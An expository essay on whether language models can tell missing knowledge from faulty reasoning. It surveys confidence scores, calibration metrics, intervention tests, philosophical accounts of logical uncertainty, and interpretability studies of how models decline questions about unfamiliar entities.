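# Whether language models can tell missing knowledge from faulty reasoning

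## How language models recall, compute and express confidence

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that predict text. A model can answer a question wrongly because it lacks a fact the answer depends on, or because it has the facts but makes a mistake while working with them. People who rely on the answer would like a warning in either case, and researchers have found several ways to get a confidence score from a model. How the models work determines what those scores can show.

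### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A separate rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats computing the probabilities and picking the token separately because each adds its own variation to the output. The probability may be almost entirely on one token or spread over many. The rule may always pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing can produce different answers to the same question on different runs.

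The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The model has no separate database of facts, so without a search tool it recalls facts only by computing with its weights. Some facts appear so rarely in the training text that the weights encode them poorly or not at all. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of the U.S. television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted. A model with no trace of that fact in its weights still computes a probability for every token, so it can name a station anyway.

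A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examines small open models with 24 to 36 layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. Some layers move information between positions, and others process it within a position. One pass through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces one prediction.

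A single pass can contain more than one step of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". They identified groups of internal features that represented Dallas, Texas and the act of naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Texas had been an intermediate step. The model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this example doesn't show how often models reason in steps.

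### The written trace

The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a model can compute in one pass. It can compute more by writing down intermediate results, which become part of the input for later passes. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

A model may have stored every fact a question requires and still be unable to combine them without writing out its reasoning. For example, answering *Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"?* requires recalling two facts, the singer and the singer's wife. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that frontier models often answer such questions correctly when they can write out the steps, but often fail when they must answer immediately. In the same study, models learned pairs of invented facts. Without writing out the steps, they could combine two new facts that had appeared in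 the same training document, but not two from separate documents.

Language models can do more and more without written reasoning. The AI safety group Redwood Research measures this by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about three minutes and found that this length doubled roughly every 373 days, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days). Informal tests of the later GPT-6 Astra suggest a good deal more than three minutes. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), *The Information* reported that Astra sends its computation through some layers repeatedly, which would let it do more before writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its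 computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example and notes that such models check earlier steps and back out of them in their traces. The trace is still an incomplete record of the computation, so a reader can find a mistake in the written steps but not one made inside a forward pass.

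### Five sources of a confidence score

The most direct source of a confidence score is the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low scores because they have more tokens, so researchers often take a per-token average, here the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that nobody has to elicit or interpret. But it measures the probability of a particular wording, so if a model is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It is Paris", the two answers split the probability between them, and neither score reflects how sure the model is of the city.

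One can also ask the model for a percentage. A typical prompt, which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prints in full, shows the model the question and its own response and requests a number from 0, for completely unsure, to 100, for absolutely certain. This works with any chatbot, but the result depends heavily on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models of the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three ways: as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The highest correlation between any two of the three was 0.25. Of the 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or above, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Under that scoring, answering is the better choice above two-thirds confidence, so a model that was really 90% confident should have answered.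 These models were small, with at most seven billion weights, and larger ones may be more consistent.

Researchers can also measure confidence less directly, without asking the model for a number. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability that the next token is "yes", a method usually called P(True). Yeom and colleagues divide that probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so if "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. Ou and colleagues object that this method combines the model's uncertainty in answering with its uncertainty in judging the answer, so either could cause a low score.

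Agreement among repeated samples can indicate a model's confidence without requiring the model to assess itself. The researcher asks the same question, say, ten times and counts how often the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. It is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, repeated sampling took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method can also mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

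The last source is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an outcome from the model's hidden state. To train one, researchers run the model on questions whose outcome they can check and save the hidden state at some layer. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Ghosh and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe at that position can give only pre-answer confidence, an estimate of whether the coming attempt will succeed, whereas a percentage the model states after answering is post-answer confidence. They also trained a second classifier on the words of the question alone. If the probe predicts no better than this classifier, it may have learned only which topics are hard, and nothing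 about the model's own state.

An overseer, meaning the person or system that decides whether to trust, check or reject an output, cannot always use all five methods. Stated percentages and agreement need only the model's text. Token probabilities and P(True) need numbers that not every provider releases, and a probe needs access to the model's internals. The scores are also not interchangeable. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, stated confidence and the probe's output had a correlation of 0.09. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods of this kind on three models and found that none was best overall. Stated percentages did best for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and probes generally did best for the other two.

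### Scoring the scores

To evaluate a confidence score, a researcher needs two things for each answer: the score, and whether the answer was right. A score is calibrated if the numbers match the frequencies, so that answers given at 70% turn out right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all answers:

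ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that would win, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

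Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Another gives each right answer 0.9 and each wrong one 0.5.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Six right answers | 0.6 each | 0.9 each |
| Four wrong answers | 0.6 each | 0.5 each |
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The first method is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers given at 0.6 are right. But it is useless for finding the four mistakes, because both answers have the same confidence in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The second method is badly calibrated, yet an overseer who checks every answer below 0.7 catches all the wrong answers without checking any right ones.

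The second method has the better (lower) Brier score because the score combines both qualities. It equals the squared calibration error, minus a term called resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the overall share of right answers and is 0.24 here. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers in each bin differs from the overall share. The first method has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24. The second has a squared calibration error of 0.106 and a resolution of 0.24, so its score is 0.106.

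This also happens with real scores. Ghosh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score. After rescaling, the stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate whatever the question.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures ranking, harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, and want every benchmark to report calibration. They reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any. Yona and colleagues put ranking first. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between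 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining doubtful questions. At 0.85, it must still withhold about 28%.

Yona and colleagues have the stronger argument for an overseer deciding which answers to check. Poor calibration can often be repaired by rescaling the scores against a set of checked answers, which leaves their order unchanged, but rescaling cannot separate answers that all have the same score. Calibration is most useful when someone has to weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would cause.

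Even a confidence score that did well on every standard metric would not show whether a model's doubt comes from missing knowledge or possible faulty reasoning. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of two answers about how old a monarch was at her coronation. In one case, it is unsure of her year of birth. In the other, it has both dates firmly stored but may subtract them incorrectly. A reference book would resolve the first doubt, but the second requires redoing the subtraction. When researchers score only the final answer, they also miss errors in earlier steps, including the kind that Yeom and colleagues describe, where a model gets the last piece of arithmetic wrong and is almost certain of the result. It is still an open question whether an overseer can use a model's confidence, hidden states or self-reports to distinguish the two kinds of doubt.

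## Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning as two sources of doubt

Silver is element 47 and gold is element 79, so the product of their atomic numbers is 3,713. A language model that recalls gold as 78, the number of its neighbour platinum, will answer 3,666 even if it multiplies correctly. A model that recalls both numbers but drops a hundred when adding may answer 3,613. Current frontier models rarely fail on problems this simple, but the same two failures occur in problems that are harder to check.

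Knowledge uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has stored a needed fact and recalls it correctly. Process uncertainty is doubt about whether the model correctly carried out the steps from the facts to the answer. If a question asks for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, for example, a periodic table would settle the first doubt and a calculator the second.

### One score, two causes

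To answer correctly, a model normally needs the right facts and then the right steps:

P(right answer) = P(facts right) × P(steps right, given right facts)

Suppose that on question A the model recalls the facts correctly with probability 0.75 and, when it does, reasons correctly with probability 0.96. On question B, these probabilities are 0.96 and 0.75. A perfectly calibrated confidence score would be 0.72 for both questions, but supplying the facts would help much more on A, and correcting the reasoning would help much more on B.

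| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Steps right, given right facts | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Right answer without help | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Right answer with a perfect lookup | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Right answer with a perfect calculator | 0.75 | 0.96 |

If the two kinds of failure are independent, 100 attempts at question A should produce about 24 failures from the facts alone, 3 from the steps alone and 1 from both. A perfect lookup would correct the 24, while a calculator would correct only the 3. If an overseer has fifty questions like A and fifty like B and looks up the facts for all of them, they can expect about 86 right answers. Using lookup for the questions like A and a calculator for those like B would raise that to 96.

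The formula ignores correct answers reached from wrong facts. A model with a wrong fact is very unlikely to get 3,713. But if the question were whether the product exceeds 3,000, a model that used 78 for gold would still answer correctly, and looking up the number would not improve its answer. The lookup figures also assume that the model reasons as well with a fact from the prompt as with one it recalled. If obscure facts tend to come with harder reasoning, a lookup will help less than the table indicates.

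### Testing by intervention

An overseer has to estimate the two factors indirectly, by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model answers question A correctly in 72 of 100 runs, and in 96 of another 100 when the prompt includes the needed facts. The chance of correct steps is then about 0.96, and dividing 0.72 by 0.96 gives an estimated 0.75 chance that the model has the facts. Supplying a calculator instead of the facts gives an estimate of that second number directly.

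This requires questions whose answers the overseer already knows. On a live question, the overseer can only see whether the answer changes. If it moves from 3,666 to 3,713 once the prompt contains both atomic numbers, the model had probably recalled one of them wrongly. Rerunning the original prompt is still a useful comparison, because the answer might have changed without the atomic numbers.

Asking again and allowing more time are cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may answer 3,713 in eight runs and 3,613 in two because its multiplication is unreliable, or 3,713 in eight and 3,666 in two because its recall is. The right answer wins the vote in both cases. A model that always takes gold for 78, or always forgets to carry, gives the same wrong answer every time. So resampling separates occasional failures from persistent ones, and failures of knowledge and of process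 can each be either. The definitions lead one to expect roughly the following:

| What went wrong | Supply the facts | Ask again | Allow more time | Supply a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never stored gold's number | Repairs it | No help | Little help | No help |
| The model stored the number but recalled another | Repairs it | Often helps | Often helps | No help |
| The model slipped once while multiplying | No help | Often helps | Often helps | Repairs it |
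| The model's way of multiplying is faulty | No help | No help | Little help | Repairs it |

An overseer can learn more from resampling by applying it to the parts of a question. If the model gives gold's atomic number correctly in ten out of ten separate requests but its answers to the full question vary, the multiplication is the more likely source of the variation.

If a lookup fails to correct an answer, the model may still have lacked the fact, because the lookup may have returned the wrong material. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested methods for correcting false answers to factual questions. When no rewording of the question had produced the right answer, methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors. The researchers suggest that success depends on whether the method supplies the missing knowledge. In the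 silver and gold example, a page about gold that doesn't give its atomic number wouldn't help.

Some research treats both kinds of failure as one. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a model can answer a question before it writes anything. They count a question as beyond the model's knowledge if the model gets it wrong when always picking the most likely token. They apply this rule to both trivia and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the answers 3,666 and 3,613 would both count as missing knowledge. They describe the rule as a practical proxy, and it works for predicting failure. But they also want the score to trigger a remedy, either retrieval for missing knowledge or slower thinking for hard problems, and a system can't determine which to use from a low score alone.

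### Facts a model has stored but does not use

A model can also know a fact and fail to produce it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this failure from ignorance in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They had three open models with seven to nine billion weights answer general-knowledge questions six times each, once always picking the most likely token and five times sampling at random. If all six answers were wrong, the researchers classed the model as lacking the fact. If all six were right, they classed the fact as known and asked the question again with a different prompt. They counted any wrong answer at that stage as an error despite knowledge.

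The researchers used four kinds of prompt. One instructed the model to be factual and precise, and another put the request in the voice of an invented person. A third, with deliberate typing errors, described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The last placed three other questions with false answers before the real one. The models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. The prompt with false answers caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual led to errors on 4% to 12% of known facts. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when given that instruction.

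Simhi and colleagues then tried adding a sentence to the prompt for both groups of errors, asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the fact, but at most 3.2% of the errors where it lacked the fact. The researchers had put questions in the first group because the model answered them correctly under one prompt, so it is less impressive that another prompt often worked too.

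In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) obtained better evidence by changing the hidden states and leaving the prompt alone. Their technique, called steering, takes the average of the hidden states behind right answers, subtracts the average behind wrong ones, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model computes a new answer. Since steering adds no facts about the question, it should mainly help when the model has already stored the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors models made despite having the knowledge and 5% to 7% of the errors where they seemed to lack the fact. The gap appeared in all three models and under all four kinds of prompt. Still, most errors in both groups remained, and the 5% to 7% suggests that the models had stored some of the facts classed as missing.

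The boundary between known and unknown facts looks sharp in this study, since fewer than 6% of questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers. Some of that sharpness comes from the sampling method. Simhi and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives one right token a probability of 0.9 and one wrong token 0.1, this raises the right token's probability to about 0.99, and the model passes all six attempts about 94% of the time. A fact can therefore count as firmly known even when the model had a one-in-ten chance of error before the rescaling.

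Kim and colleagues use a much more lenient test. They count a fact as accessible if the model gives the right answer under any of the rewordings, instructions and sampling settings they try. They call a confident error on an accessible fact a semantic illusion, after a puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. With ten rewordings per question and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors made by two small models were on accessible facts, and 36% were confident errors on facts that the models got wrong under every variation.

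More rewordings can only move a fact from inaccessible to accessible, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of inaccessible facts as an upper bound. A lucky guess can also make a fact look accessible. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of guessing correctly has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in thirty independent attempts. This matters because, for the median accessible question, one model answered only 17% of the thirty rewordings correctly and the other only 13%. Many of these facts would fail the six-out-of-six test, so the same error may count as ignorance in one study and as a failure to use knowledge in the other.

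*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a model can give a wrong answer with certainty even when it is able to answer the question correctly.

All of these are knowledge failures as defined above, because the needed fact never reached the answer. The questions involve almost no reasoning, so the two research groups were dividing knowledge uncertainty into storage and recall, and their results hardly involve process uncertainty. A successful lookup fixes both storage and recall failures, while rewording the question fixes only recall failures. The failure would be one of process if the model wrote that gold's atomic number is 79 and then multiplied by 78.

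### Where the line blurs

A model may have seen "47 × 79 = 3,713" in its training text and repeat it. The product is then a stored fact, and a wrong product would be a failure of knowledge, even though a calculator would fix it. Another model, or the same model on another occasion, may work the product out. Recall and reasoning can also both contribute to one answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through Texas and through a shortcut at the same time. A wrong answer to the same question can therefore be a failure of knowledge or of reasoning, depending on how the model got it. Changing the numbers can help tell these apart, because a model that has memorized common products but can't multiply will do much worse on unfamiliar pairs of the same length.

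Theorems cause a different problem, because a proof uses them both as facts and to justify its steps. For example, every differentiable function is continuous, but the reverse is false. A model that recalls this theorem backwards may conclude that a function is differentiable because it is continuous, and a reader would mark that line of the proof as an invalid step. The error came from the model's memory if it proves the result correctly once the prompt states the theorem, and from its reasoning if it can state the theorem correctly but still applies it backwards.

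The same difficulty arises in ordinary multiplication. Working out 47 × 79 on paper requires knowing that 7 × 9 is 63, and a model that has stored 56 instead will make what looks like a calculation error. If the steps are divided finely enough, many of them become acts of recall. An overseer has to choose how finely to divide them, and can sensibly base that choice on the available remedies. It makes sense to treat atomic numbers as facts because one can look them up, and to treat single-digit products as part of the calculation because a calculator handles them all at once.

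A model can recall some facts only after reasoning first. It might fail to give gold's atomic number immediately but succeed after writing that platinum is 78 and gold comes next. In that case, the extra time fixed a failure of recall, so improvement with more time doesn't prove process uncertainty. Supplying the number is a better test. If that helps as much as the extra time did, the model was probably using the time to find the fact.

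Despite these cases, the distinction between missing knowledge and faulty reasoning is still useful for describing what would fix an answer. It is much less useful for classifying individual mistakes, because some can be fixed by either remedy and others need both. This makes it hard to decide which replies to count as correct in benchmarks where models must name the source of their doubt. Estimates of how much each remedy would help are easier to defend than labels for individual mistakes. On question A, a perfect lookup would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points, and a perfect calculator would raise it by 3.

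### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Research on prediction more often divides uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and epistemic, which comes from the predictor's ignorance. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gave "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low probability is a warning, because there was a right answer to know, which is Sweden. If it writes that Sweden has beautiful lakes and gave "lakes" 5%, nothing is wrong, because the sentence could just as well have continued with "landscapes" or "cities".

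Knowledge uncertainty and process uncertainty are both epistemic in this sense. Gold has one atomic number and 47 × 79 has one value, so doubt about either reflects a limitation of the model. The paper's methods aren't designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues labeled tokens for their experiments by finding places where a small model was unsure and a much larger one was almost certain. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, the two models disagreed strongly over details such as the name of his doctoral supervisor. They could disagree just as strongly over the digits of a product that only the larger model can calculate.

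A second method, which needs only one model, places a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", before the same sentence with the last word missing. If the model becomes much more confident of "Norway", it is treating the gap as having a single right answer that it can copy. If the sentence is about Sweden's beautiful lakes, the model should still give other words some probability. With LLaMA models, this test identified epistemic uncertainty with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for simple thresholds on the spread of the probabilities. It failed with the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the preceding text. A missing fact and an unfinished multiplication both have a single right answer, so the test would probably not distinguish them.

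### Reasoners that never miscalculate

Standard probability theory cannot represent process uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain that silver's atomic number is 47 and gold's is 79 must therefore also be certain that their product is 3,713. The second factor in the formula for a right answer would always be 1, and question B could not exist. The theory assumes an ideal reasoner who may lack facts about the world but sees every consequence of the facts it has, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

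The usual defence involves betting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that 47 × 79 is 3,713 and sells, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The seller is bound to lose 30 cents, since the product can't be anything else. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and under the theory, being exposed to one is a sign of irrational beliefs. Yet 70% may be a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't done the multiplication.

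*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we haven't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss. This is uncertainty about the world, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed. Or we may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking alone can remove it.

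In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about implications so that it applies only once a person has established that A implies B. This allows a person to be unsure of the result of a multiplication they haven't finished. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the relaxed rule does not determine what probability the person should assign before then.

Their own answer, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and the reasoner has to set prices before the proofs arrive. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount should be able to make unlimited profits from those prices. A strategy is efficiently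 computable if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it allows losses that only an enormous calculation could reveal, though the reasoner still mustn't keep losing to patterns that are easy to spot.

The researchers give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that sensible behaviour follows. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. The same idea applies to a small problem such as 47 × 79. Since 7 × 9 ends in 3, the answer must too, so a reasoner can rule out 3,666 before finishing the multiplication, but not 3,613. The algorithm is of no practical use for checking a language model, because it wastes computation and its guarantees concern the very long run. Its value is in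 showing that a reasoner can have principled degrees of belief about calculations it hasn't completed.

A model that has answered 3,713 is in a different position, because it has finished the calculation and the remaining doubt is whether it did so correctly. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an everyday example. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip, and everyone can see the total. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired or unsure. Christensen argues that the first diner should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

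Nobody at the table lacks a fact, so the disagreement is evidence that someone miscalculated. The first diner has no grounds for blaming his friend's arithmetic over his own, except that her result differs from his, and she could say the same of him. Another philosopher, Richard Foley, has argued that a conflicting opinion can itself be a reason to discount the person who holds it, but that seems wrong in this case. Two runs of one language model that give 3,713 and 3,613 are in a similar position, but both may share a persistent fault. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who make their mistakes independently.

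Doubt of this kind is reasonable even when nobody disagrees. *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen, 2007) describes a man who proves a theorem, T, and checks the proof several times. M is the claim that he believes T falsely because of a mistake in his thinking. If M is true, T is false, so his confidence in T can be no higher than 1 − P(M). He has made errors in balancing his chequebook even after careful checking, so P(M) is above zero and his confidence in T should be below 1. But probability theory requires complete certainty about any theorem of logic.

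Christensen offers a stronger case to answer the objection that a correct proof of T also proves there was no mistake. A trusted colleague tells the man that someone has drugged his coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people, and those affected don't notice any difficulty. Even if he is among the immune 1% and his proof is flawless, it would be irrational for him to remain certain. For a language model, the equivalent of the colleague's report is a track record. If a model gets one in four calculations of a certain type wrong, and nothing distinguishes the current one, its confidence in the result should be about 0.75, even when the result is right.

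The drug also limits how much the man can gain by thinking longer, because he would recheck his proof with the same impaired judgment. More time resolves a doubt about an unfinished calculation, but if the doubt is about whether the method is reliable, the overseer needs a check that doesn't share the method's faults, such as a calculator or a different way of reaching the answer.

### Two meanings of a process error

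People who look for errors inside a reasoning trace use two different standards. By one, a step is wrong if it doesn't follow from what came before, as when a model writes that 47 × 80 is 3,670. By the other, a step is wrong if the model is no longer likely to reach the right answer after taking it. The measure for this is the continuation value:

continuation value after step t = P(right final answer, given the question and steps 1 to t)

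Researchers estimate the value of step t in a reasoning trace by cutting the trace after that step, letting the model continue from there many times, and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. If 18 of 20 continuations end correctly, the value is about 0.9. By this standard, a sharp fall in value from one step to the next marks an error.

A valid step can lower a model's chance of reaching the right answer. Since 47 is 63 − 16 and 79 is 63 + 16, a model may rewrite 47 × 79 as 63² − 16², which correctly gives 3,969 − 256 = 3,713. But this is a poor choice for a model that is bad at squaring two-digit numbers. Such a model might succeed in only 10 of 20 continuations from that point, compared with 18 of 20 if it used ordinary multiplication.

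An invalid step may also do no harm. If the model writes that 47 × 80 is 3,670 but corrects this to 3,760 in most continuations, the value hardly falls. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the model calculates 47 × 80 as 3,770 and then subtracts 57 instead of 47, it still gets the correct answer, 3,713.

Unlike validity, continuation value depends on which model continues the trace. A stronger model, or the same model with a calculator, might finish the calculation from 63² − 16² correctly almost every time. Developers of process reward models, which score each step of a trace, therefore have to choose whether their training labels should measure validity or continuation value. The term "process error" fits the invalid step better, because the reasoning is still wrong even if the final answer is right.

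A fall in continuation value also doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. If a model writes that gold is element 78 and carries on, the value drops almost to zero at that line, even though every later step may be valid. To find the cause, an overseer can apply the intervention tests where the value fell, continuing the trace with the correct atomic numbers in the prompt, and separately with a calculator, to see which restores the right answer.

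## How well models recognise facts they do not know

The intervention tests need several runs per question, so an overseer would save work if a model could recognise which facts it lacks. Telling it to answer only when it knows isn't enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion weights, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

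Models do decline many questions of this sort, though, and researchers have worked out part of the mechanism.

### Declining by default

Training a model only to continue text does not teach it to decline when it lacks a fact. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the question in a chat, its training as an assistant led it to reply that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

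Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside the model that responds to how familiar a name is. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the model's internal state that each correspond to a concept, and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another. A group of features that leads to "I can't answer" replies is active by default in a chat. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities, which suppress the default group, and the model answers. "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-entity features strongly enough, so the model declines.

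The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the known-answer features, the model said that Michael Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the account less well. Switching on the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to set features well above their natural levels to have an effect. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this circuit is probably one of several influences on whether the model answers.

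The circuit can also fail to prevent a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and the model declined when the researchers suppressed them enough. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. A model can be familiar with a person without knowing a particular fact about them, so it can have plenty stored about Karpathy but no list of his papers.

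### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions are active only for one recognisable kind of input.

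The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then gave every direction a score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

To find directions for unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a direction that worked only for films would rank low. The best directions were in the middle layers. One direction for known entities was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The directions for unknown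 entities were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which is a good check because the models almost certainly did not know those songs.

Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the smaller Gemma chat model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although it once led the model to invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the directions in the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training probably reused a mechanism the model already had.

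The same directions also affect recall. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and some carry facts from an entity's name to the position where the answer will appear. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction, these heads copied less information from the name, even when the model knew the entity. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has stored.

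An overseer who simply asks the model gets less of this information. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma tended to favour "yes" even for unknown entities.

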